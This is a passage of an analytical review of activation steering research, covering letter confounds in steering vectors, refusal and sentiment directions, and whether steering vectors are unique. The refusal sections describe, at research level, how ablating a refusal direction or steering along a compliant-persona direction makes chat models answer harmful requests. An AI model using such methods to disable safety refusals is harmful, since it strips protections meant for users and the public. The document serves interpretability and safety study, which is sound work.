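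The vectors seem to carry some meaning. If a vector only raised the old target letter and lowered the old source letter by the same amount, leaving the third letter unchanged, its meaning effect in the second row would be minus half its letter effect, or −1.50. The measured value of −0.33 is well above that. If a letter push and a meaning push of this form add together, the implied strengths are about 3.8 for the letter and 1.6 for the meaning in the second row, and 3.4 and 0.8 in the third.

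C was also always the third option in these prompts. To separate the effect of the letter from that of its position, Gao and colleagues reordered the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, which gave 108 versions of the test. They counted Z and 3 as the counterparts of C.

| Model | Meaning | Letter or counterpart | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
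| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Qwen was the only model in which meaning had the largest effect. The letter effect shrank with the new symbols. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 with A, B, C to 0.28 with X, Y, Z. Much of the effect therefore depends on the specific letters used in extraction.

The unsteered models classified only 47 to 51 percent of the situations correctly, when guessing would get 33 percent right, so the new assignments might have confused them. But the letter effect still exceeded the meaning effect on the pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments.

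### A small component that carries the letter

To locate the letter effect within the vector, Gao and colleagues computed how small changes to the activation alter the model's preference for one letter over another. In each model, 4 to 16 directions accounted for more than 90 percent of this sensitivity. The component of the steering vector within those directions had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0 percent.

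A random vector in a space of several thousand dimensions would have less than half a percent of its squared length in so few directions, so the overlap isn't due to chance. The remainder's weak effect is less surprising, because Gao and colleagues chose the directions for their influence on the letters. It also doesn't show that the remainder lacks the concept, because the test measures meaning through letter probabilities too, and a component that hardly affects the letters can't score well on either letters or meaning.

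The letter effect also depends on the layer. For vectors of equal length, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.06 halfway through the models, on a scale of probability differences. Three quarters of the way through, the letter effect was larger by 0.24. Vectors from middle layers may therefore be less affected by this confound. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues both steered Llama-2 at layer 13 of 32.

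Extracting the vector at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appear, reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004. The meaning effect was then only 0.007, so at this layer, avoiding the answer options removed the confound but did not produce a vector that worked.

### Results on other tasks

Editing selected attention heads instead of the whole activation gave the same pattern on NormBank in the three models where it worked. The letter effect stayed above 6 under every new assignment, while the meaning effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

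The results differed by model on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Under all five new assignments, the letter effect was larger than the meaning effect in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but smaller in Qwen. Averaged over the four models, the letter effect was larger under all five assignments, and the meaning effect was positive under three. Qwen was also the most accurate model under most assignments, but accuracy cannot fully explain the difference, since Gemma classified about 65 percent of the examples correctly and still had a larger letter effect.

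Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people judge as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result to NormBank. The average meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five new assignments. This is good evidence that a steering vector can carry the meaning of a label even when the researcher extracts it with fixed letters.

However, the difference from the NormBank results may be due more to the layer than to the task. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, Gao and colleagues took the Social Chemistry vectors from earlier layers than the NormBank vectors, and meaning had the larger effect in middle layers on NormBank too. The steering strength and the way of pairing examples also differed. Testing both datasets at the same layers would show how much the task matters.

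### Free-form answers

People who steer a model usually want to change what it writes, and its preference between two answer letters is only a proxy for that. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that the two generally correlate. Gao and colleagues checked this for published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. Three language models rated how strongly each of 918 free-form answers showed the behavior, on a scale from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180 answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human raters.

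| Behavior | Change in multiple-choice preference | Change in rating of free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.32 | 1.60 |
| Refusal | 3.28 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | 1.11 |

The columns use different units, so only the presence and sign of an effect can be compared. The refusal vector strongly shifted the choice between prepared answers but did not increase refusals in the models' written answers. The sycophancy vector had no useful effect on the multiple-choice test but made the written answers more sycophantic. The averages hide large differences between the models. Nearly all of the hallucination effect came from the larger model, and most of the sycophancy effect came from the smaller one.

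Answer letters cannot explain the refusal result. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94 to 110 percent of their original effect on the intended answer, as expected if the extraction data had balanced the letters. A vector can therefore keep its effect when the letters are swapped and still affect only the choice between given answers.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports broader transfer in free-form reasoning. The models answered questions that came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark attributed to a Stanford professor. The steering vectors were meant to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built with one type of cue worked about as well on the other types as vectors built for those types,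 and vectors also transferred between three question sets. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions. Mentions rose by 26 percentage points on one set and 6 on another. In two smaller models, steering had little or no consistent effect.

On the questions with the largest effect, the share of answers that matched the cue rose only from 32 to 35 percent. Among those answers, the share that did not mention the cue fell from 31 to 5 percent. Following the cue more often therefore does not fully explain why Gemma mentioned it more often.

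Four ways of constructing the vector gave similar results, including one that optimized it toward a general intention to consider the hints in the problem. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of one contrastive dataset. However, the vectors may not share a single direction for faithful reasoning, since one of them transferred well without being aligned with the others. Steering in many different directions might make this model mention cues more often. Comparing these vectors with random vectors of the same length could test this.

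### Which gains follow the meaning

Gao and colleagues also used the letter test to build a better vector. They extracted one vector under each of the six assignments, averaged them so that the letter shifts largely cancelled, and rescaled the result to the original length. On NormBank, the gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, close to the rough estimate of the meaning component above. In the 108-version test, the averaged vector made meaning have a larger effect than the letter in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, while the letter still had a slightly larger effect in Mistral.

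The balanced vector also beat the original when the models had to answer with the label itself, such as "expected", gaining 3.91 compared with 2.85. But a vector built only from the label words, without any situation to judge, gained 2.62, so a preference for a word can raise scores on this test too. None of the vectors made the models better at telling which of two contexts made a behavior more acceptable, which is unsurprising because steering adds the same vector in both.

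The gains on Social Chemistry 101, Qwen's gains on MNLI, and the roughly one quarter of the NormBank gain that remains after balancing can be attributed to the meaning of the labels, at least in the sense that they follow a label when its letter changes. The rest of the NormBank gain and most of the MNLI gain in Gemma, Llama and Mistral cannot. Among the published vectors, the hallucination vector has the strongest support, because its effect persists when the letters are swapped and also appears in text the larger Llama-2 model writes. For the 40 datasets of Tan and colleagues, balancing the letters rules out a constant push toward A or B, but testing in a single answer format doesn't show how much of the remaining effect reflects the trait.

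## Interventions on refusal and sentiment directions

Gao and colleagues tested a published refusal vector and found that it changed which prepared answer a model preferred, but not how often the model refused when writing its own answers. Directions from a different contrast, between harmful and harmless requests, do change what models write. The claim that refusal and sentiment each have a single direction rests mainly on interventions of this kind.

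### A direction for refusing harmful requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from four safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They computed the difference of means at every layer for each token position after the instruction, and kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts.

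When Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction on 100 new harmful instructions, the models refused far less often and produced unsafe text. Adding the direction on 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse them. The researchers detected refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used another model to judge whether the answers were unsafe.

Ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models refuse.

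Refusal depended on the direction more in some models than in others. With their default system prompts, the Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of harmful requests after ablation, but the Llama-2 models complied with only 4 to 23 percent. The Llama-2 result depended heavily on the system prompt, and the prompt's content did not fully explain why.

The main comparison was with the unmodified model, not with random or shuffled-label directions. The refusal direction also had an advantage because it was selected from many candidates. Another result avoids both problems because it doesn't involve editing activations. In the smallest Qwen model, a string known to stop refusals also lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not.

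### Harmfulness and refusal in the same contrast

One harmful request in this work is for a defamatory article about a US president, and one harmless request is for three health benefits of yoga. The two differ in topic, the kind of text requested, harmfulness and whether the model refuses. The harmful and harmless sets also come from different collections, each with its own style. All these differences can contribute to the difference of means.

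Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. When they added the direction while Gemma 7B processed the yoga request, the model declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". One would expect this answer if the direction represented harm, but a model pushed to refuse may also give the reason that usually accompanies a refusal.

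Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, collected such prompts for Gemma-2-9B. Suppose that harmfulness shifts the activation by a vector $a$ and refusal by a vector $r$, and that the shifts add. For each contrast, the table gives the difference these assumptions predict and the measured cosine with the usual contrast.

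| Contrast | Predicted difference | Cosine with the usual contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless (the usual contrast) | $a+r$ | 0.92 (between samples) |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | $r$ | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | $r$ | 0.10 |

If the shifts were additive, the last two contrasts would give the same direction, but their cosine was only 0.28. Directions built from separate samples of refused and answered harmless prompts had a cosine of 0.77, so sampling noise cannot explain the figure of 0.10. Joad and colleagues infer that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests and is not a general refusal axis.

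However, harmless requests that a model refuses often sound harmful, and harmful requests that it answers may have unusual wording. The usual direction moved closer to the refusal contrasts when Joad and colleagues rebuilt it from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in wording. The cosines rose from 0.47 and 0.10 to 0.68 and 0.39.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted that refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones form separate clusters, which could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. They addressed this ambiguity by using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a token after it.

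*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that steering models along the harmfulness direction led them to classify harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing whether they classified the instruction as harmful. Models could also refuse instructions they classified as harmless.

In one of these tests, the model had to reply "No" or "Certainly" to a question about the instruction. "No" can express a judgment or begin a refusal, so this test alone does not cleanly separate the two. Zhao and colleagues said in an online discussion that if the model is not limited to these two replies, steering it toward refusal may make it decline to answer or say something similar to "No". *HARC* (2026) nevertheless builds on the distinction in later work, describing a training method that links the two directions to make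 models safer.

Zhao and colleagues found that steering along a direction taken from token positions after the instruction makes a model refuse without making it judge the request harmful. Joad's cosine similarities in Gemma, however, link a direction from a similar position to harmful content. These findings could be reconciled if models refuse harmful requests along one direction and refuse for other reasons along different ones.

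### Eleven kinds of refusal

To test this possibility, Joad and colleagues built directions for 11 categories of refusal from four benchmarks. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and tasks it cannot do. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

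In Gemma, separate samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with average cosines above 0.95. Directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

A cosine of about 0.5 might suggest that two categories have a refusal component in common, but the dataset can produce this value by itself. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. Let $m$ be that average, and let $a$ and $b$ now stand for the averages of two refusal categories. If the three points are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the angle at $m$ is 60 degrees:

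$$\frac{(a-m)\cdot(b-m)}{\lVert a-m\rVert\,\lVert b-m\rVert}=\cos 60^\circ=0.5 .$$

Any three unrelated, equally spaced groups of prompts would therefore give a similarity of 0.5. Comparing each category with its own harmless prompts, matched in topic and wording, would show how much similarity remains without the common pool. The evidence for differences between categories is stronger than the evidence for similarity, because the common pool tends to hide differences.

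Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They balanced the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At the chosen steering strength, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. They concluded that the directions act as a single control on refusal.

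But when a model refuses nearly every prompt, the directions' effects can't differ much. At 60 percent of full strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 47 percent for the incomplete-question direction to 100 percent for several safety directions. In Qwen, the incomplete-question direction did not increase refusals even at full strength. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the effects become nearly identical only at high strength and that the curves differ at moderate strength.

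The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. With most of the safety directions, it mainly called the request harmful or unethical. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the first direction more often produced safety reasons.

The categories differed more under ablation than under steering. Joad and colleagues tested only prompts that Gemma originally refused, so the refusal rates before ablation were 100 percent. After they ablated a direction built from safety prompts, Gemma refused at most 15 percent of the requests in each safety category, but 34 to 45 percent in each of the four categories unrelated to safety.

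Mixed directions varied widely in effect depending on which prompts were sampled. In Qwen-7B, five directions built the same way from different samples of all 11 categories stopped between 17 and 64 percent of refusals. Joad and colleagues cite the broad effect of mixed directions as evidence that the categories share a core. Their summary reports 70 to 87 percent of refusals stopped, but that range comes from the best-performing selections of prompts. Simple mixtures like these five stopped an average of 35 to 46 percent, depending on the model, so the evidence for a shared core is weaker than the summary suggests.

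### Keeping the topic and changing the refusal

The 11 categories could differ in topic as well as in the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt that called for refusal, which gave 18 topics. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12 percent of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories. Every category contained more than one topic, but the mix of topics differed between categories.

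As a more direct control, Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction, keeping their topics but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests and counted the reasons the model gave for refusing.

| Original prompts | Refusal the new prompts invite | Intended reason, unsteered | Intended reason, steered |
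|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model lacks the ability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety | The request is unclear | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Safety | The model cannot handle the format | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Unclear request | Safety | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Missing ability | Safety | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Unsupported format | Safety | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only the increase from 6 to 26 responses is clearly too large to be due to chance. It shows that prompts on the same topics can yield a direction that produces a different kind of refusal. The increases of between 4 and 7 responses are too small to support a firm conclusion, and two of the rewrites had no positive effect.

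Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing. Their control doesn't fully support this conclusion because it compares steering only with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how the original direction would have changed the same 50 responses. Rewriting a prompt to invite refusal for a different reason also changes its wording and often its harmfulness, even when the topic stays the same.

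### Regions of refusal directions

A difference of means gives one vector per dataset, so finding several directions requires either several datasets or another method. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions with the intended effects on refusal and little effect on answers to harmless requests. They also looked for whole regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every combination of $N$ orthogonal vectors with weights that are not negative:

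$$\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions that influenced refusal in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, starting at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

A small cone could exist even if refusal depended on only one dimension. Suppose refusal depends on the activation's component along a unit vector $r$, and the activation has no other component. Ablating a direction at an angle $\theta$ to $r$ leaves a share $1-\cos^2\theta$ of that component. If refusal fails once half the component is removed, ablating any direction within 45 degrees of $r$ will disable refusal.

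Five dimensions are harder to explain this way. The squared cosines between $r$ and five orthogonal vectors sum to at most 1, so at least one vector removes no more than a fifth of the component along $r$. For the explanation to hold, refusal would have to fail after that small a loss. This is only a rough guide, because real activations contain many other components and ablation at many layers can have a cumulative effect.

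Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Orthogonal directions can therefore influence refusal through the same mechanism.

They then imposed the stricter condition that ablating one direction must leave the activation's cosine with the other nearly unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still weakened refusal significantly more than random vectors did, though each additional direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, as expected if they act on partly separate mechanisms.

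All the searches used the same target responses, which Wollschläger and colleagues had generated with the difference-of-means direction. They note that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. It also means the searches were for different ways to produce the same outputs, not for naturally different kinds of refusal.

Refusal may also depend on directions that represent other concepts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a direction for a compliant persona. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the persona direction lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97 to 2 percent. But 56 percent of the steered responses were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so much of the drop reflects damage to the output.

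Removing the persona direction afterward restored the refusal rate to 97 percent, while removing a random direction left it at 2 percent. Zhong and Li take this as their strongest evidence that the persona controls whether refusal is expressed. But they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later still restored the refusal rate to 86 percent, but this too may work by removing what remained of the added vector. The random control shows that the effect depended on which direction was removed, but it does not show that adding a random vector of the same size would have left refusal intact.

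*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that intervening on one behavior, such as refusal or sycophancy, also altered others in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These side effects tended to be larger when the behaviors occupied overlapping subspaces. A successful intervention on refusal therefore does not show that the direction used affects only refusal.

Of the four claims about a concept direction, the interventions most strongly support the claim that the model uses it. Two-class data always yield one vector, but removing that vector need not stop refusals, and adding it need not cause them. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 models. The activations also clearly distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but this is weak evidence that refusal itself can be decoded, because the two sets differ in many ways.

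There is little evidence that the refusal direction is specific to refusal, since the usual contrast combines refusal with harmfulness and other contrasts separate the two. The original experiments showed that one direction is enough to change much of the behavior, but they didn't show that the model represents refusal in only one dimension. That is unlikely, given the different kinds of refusal and the independent directions reported by Wollschläger and colleagues.

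### A sentiment direction from a template

Researchers can change a prompt's sentiment by varying single words and leaving the rest alone, so fewer unrelated differences can affect the direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Their template produced prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with words such as "horrible" and "hated" in the negative versions.

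"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" extracted a sentiment direction from the activations at the adjectives in its prompts with five methods: difference of means, logistic regression, the first principal component, clustering into two groups, and distributed alignment search, which optimizes the direction for its effect on the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and their cosines with a random direction were at most 0.024.

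The methods agree partly because of the word list. If a dataset contains only strongly positive and strongly negative adjectives, polarity will probably be the largest difference between them, and every method will find roughly the line from one group to the other. The rank bound does not fully explain the agreement, because clustering and principal components use no labels and could have found some other difference. Their success shows that polarity dominates the activations for these adjectives, but it does not show that polarity dominates for text in general.

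Tigges and colleagues also tested the sentiment direction outside the template, on words from ordinary web text with the most extreme scores along it. GPT-4's labels agreed with the direction for 78 to 89 percent of these words, depending on the extraction method. In 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word's score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 percent of cases. In later layers, the direction therefore reflects context as well as the usual tone of individual words.

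### Exchanging and removing sentiment

To test whether models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran a positive and a negative prompt of the same length and exchanged only the component along it:

$$h'=h+\big(\hat v\cdot(h_{\text{other}}-h)\big)\,\hat v .$$

If $h=(1,4)$, $h_{\text{other}}=(-1,2)$ and $\hat v=(1,0)$, replacing the component of $h$ along $\hat v$ with the other prompt's component gives $(-1,4)$. The second coordinate is unchanged. Replacing the component keeps the activation closer to values the model normally produces than adding a large vector would.

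They measured how far the exchange moved the model's preference toward that of the other prompt, where 100 percent is a complete shift, and how often the preferred answer flipped. The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B on the template and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best.

| Direction | Template: shift | Template: flipped | Treebank: shift | Treebank: flipped |
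|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search, one dimension | 110% | 100% | 47% | 54% |
| Alignment search, two dimensions | 110% | 96% | 43% | 49% |
| Alignment search, three dimensions | 110% | 96% | 36% | 39% |
| Difference of means | 74% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 86% | 31% | 17% |
| First principal component | 63% | 73% | 18% | 12% |
| Random | under 1% | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

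The direction computed from a few dozen adjectives also works on sentences written by people, which would not happen if it were specific to the exact template. But the transfer is partial, and the Treebank and the template both consist of film reviews. Tigges and colleagues also kept only the Treebank phrases that the model already classified correctly.

The two- and three-dimensional searches are a weak test of whether sentiment needs only one dimension, because the template contrasts only two kinds of prompt. Adding dimensions did not improve the result, but if real reviews express sentiment along further dimensions, the template may not contain the information needed to learn them. The lower Treebank scores for two and three dimensions are consistent with the extra dimensions fitting incidental features of the template.

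Ablation gave similar results in Pythia-2.8B. Tigges and colleagues chose Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than one percent.

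The advantage over random directions is large, but random directions are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would use other directions from the same template, such as a direction that separates common adjectives from rare ones or a direction fitted to shuffled labels.

At commas, almost everything the model used for this task seems to lie along one direction. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have stored information there about the words before them.

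The direction accounted for less of the effect at the adjectives and verbs in the template. Exchanging everything that nine attention heads in GPT-2 small received from these words reduced the preference for the correct answer by 75 percent and flipped 97 percent of answers. Exchanging only the sentiment component reduced the preference by 55 percent and flipped 58 percent of answers. About a quarter of the effect on the preference therefore came from other dimensions, even though the prompts were made to vary only in sentiment.

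Tigges and colleagues doubted that the sentiment direction they had found was universal. They thought it might be only the main component of several directions that models use for different sentiment tasks, and they suspected that it could be split into more specific features.

### Sentiment across tones and audiences

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) used a larger and more varied dataset. GPT-4o wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, once in each of four tones, such as formal and casual, and once for each of four audiences, such as specialists and children, for a total of 3,536 texts. The study covered one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

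A sentiment direction computed by averaging the pair differences for 155 events had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the average difference for 33 other events. For individual pairs, however, the direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference.

Averaging explains how both results can hold. Suppose that each pair difference is a common shift of length 1 plus an unrelated remainder of length 2, so that the common shift makes up 20 percent of the squared length. The test average for tones combines 33 events and four tones, or 132 differences. If the remainders are independent, their average has length $2/\sqrt{132}\approx0.17$, and the cosine with the common shift is

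$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.17^2}}\approx0.99 .$$

Du and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the pair differences and found that part of what was left depends on tone and audience. They classified each remainder by its similarity to the average for each tone. Accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled tone labels. The margin for audiences was 5 to 33 points.

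They then erased the dimensions associated with tone from the stored differences. This left an average of 46 to 54 percent of the tone information across three measures. Erasing random dimensions left all of it, and erasing dimensions fitted to shuffled labels left 97 to 98 percent, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the loss. But this test edits stored vectors, so it cannot show that a model uses the tone-dependent part when it processes sentiment.

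A separate experiment steered Llama's writing toward another tone, using vectors computed from the average activation for each tone across positive and negative texts combined. A language model judged the steered text closer to the target tone in 93 percent of comparisons, which included a random direction and directions for other tones as controls. The text kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. The experiment therefore shows that tone can change without changing sentiment, but leaves open whether a model's representation of sentiment depends on tone.

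Du and colleagues conclude that one direction does not fully describe sentiment. The direction captures a low share of the activation difference in individual pairs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two texts also describe different outcomes. In one pair about a change to a restaurant reservation, the positive text describes clear information and the negative text describes guests who had to wait, so the difference between their activations reflects information and waiting as well as approval. Steering along only the part of the sentiment differences that depends on tone would test the conclusion more directly.

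The evidence that the direction is specific to its concept is stronger for sentiment than for refusal, because the sentiment direction responds to negation and works on reviews outside the template. The interventions also support the claims that sentiment can be decoded from the direction and that models use it, at least in the small models that Tigges and colleagues studied. They support the claim that sentiment is one-dimensional only at commas. That result goes beyond what a two-class contrast guarantees, because the comparison removed the whole activation, which could have had a much larger effect. Elsewhere, one direction carries much of the sentiment that models use in film reviews, but a substantial part of the effect comes from outside that direction.

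## What interventions reveal about uniqueness and dimension

The interventions on refusal and sentiment show that a direction can affect the output. They don't show whether other directions would have worked as well, or how many dimensions the model uses for each concept.

### Steering vectors with an inert part

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior can never single out one steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the change in each output logit when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Steering by $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha Jv$ when $\alpha$ is small. If $Jv_0=0$, then

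$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv ,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. All the vectors $v_0$ with this property make up the null space of $J$. It has $d-r$ dimensions if the activation has $d$ dimensions and $J$ has rank $r$.

For example, suppose the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates. Then (3, 1, 0), (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −20) steer identically because their first two coordinates are the same, but (1, 3, 0) has a different effect. The argument shows that a steering vector can have an inert part, which a researcher could remove by choosing the shortest equivalent vector, (3, 1, 0). It does not show that a different active part would work as well.

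The size of the null space in a real model has to be measured, because a language model has far more logits than activation dimensions and $J$ could have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the dimensions with noticeable variation, rather than measuring the rank of $J$. They found 57 to 63 such dimensions of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, one activation from each of 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions in any model, so the counts had to be far below the total. Pushing an activation along a direction in which activations rarely vary can also strongly affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those in the null space.

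### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the two models toward formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using a difference of means from 50 prompt pairs for each trait. Existing text classifiers scored the outputs from 0 to 1. They compared vectors using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated two vectors as equivalent when $d$ was below 0.2.

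The main test used the sum of the steering vector $v$ and a random unit vector orthogonal to it. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, $v$ was not rescaled. If $v$ has length 10, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with $v$, so we would expect the same behavior with or without a null space.

Adding even a random vector as long as $v$ would leave a sum whose cosine with $v$ is 0.71. In the anti-sycophancy experiment on Qwen3-14B, directions about that close to the original kept 91 percent of its effect. Every such sum still contains $v$, so to show that $v$ is arbitrary, a researcher would have to steer with the random vector alone and get the same result.

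A separate test with random vectors of the same length as $v$ suggests that the added vectors did affect the model's output. Adding one moved the next-token logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with $v$ did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the trait scores may have stayed similar because random changes to the logits do not consistently favor one trait, which is a different explanation from a null space.

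They also found that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further than adding one to it, which they took as support for equivalence. But replacing $v$ also removes its contribution. If the contributions of $v$ and the random vector to the logits are roughly at right angles, with lengths $a$ and $b$, the expected distance is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is more than the distance $b$ from adding the random vector alone. For formality in Llama, $a$ was 119.1 and $b$ was 64.4, which predicts 135.4. The measured distance was 136.6, so the result follows largely from the experiment's design.

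Another test compared the difference of means with the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.26 in absolute value. This would be strong evidence against a unique direction if both vectors steered well, but $d$ can also be small when neither does. For example, if a trait scores 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with one vector and 0.51 with the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $d$ is 0.1 and the vectors count as equivalent even though neither changes the score much.

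Telling these cases apart requires knowing the effect relative to no steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that steering reliably shifted behavior, and they plot the trait scores for $v$ and for $v$ plus a random vector, starting from a steering strength of zero. They don't give numbers for the size of the shift, and the plot doesn't include the principal component, so the comparison doesn't establish that two different vectors can both steer a trait effectively.

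The vectors also looked less alike in a test with changed prompts. For truthfulness and agreeableness, $d$ was about 0.7 on prompts similar to those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the high variance of the classifiers' scores, but $d$ is a difference divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make $d$ smaller for a given difference.

A component orthogonal to a concept direction can still affect steering. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each steering vector into a part along the activation difference for the particular prompt and a part orthogonal to it. When they shrank the orthogonal part in Gemma-2B-IT, the target concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. If the orthogonal part had no effect, shrinking it would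 have changed nothing, though some of the change may have come from shortening the whole vector.

### Two effective edits with little in common

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* provides better evidence that different edits can produce the same answer. It compares two interventions that both work on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves.

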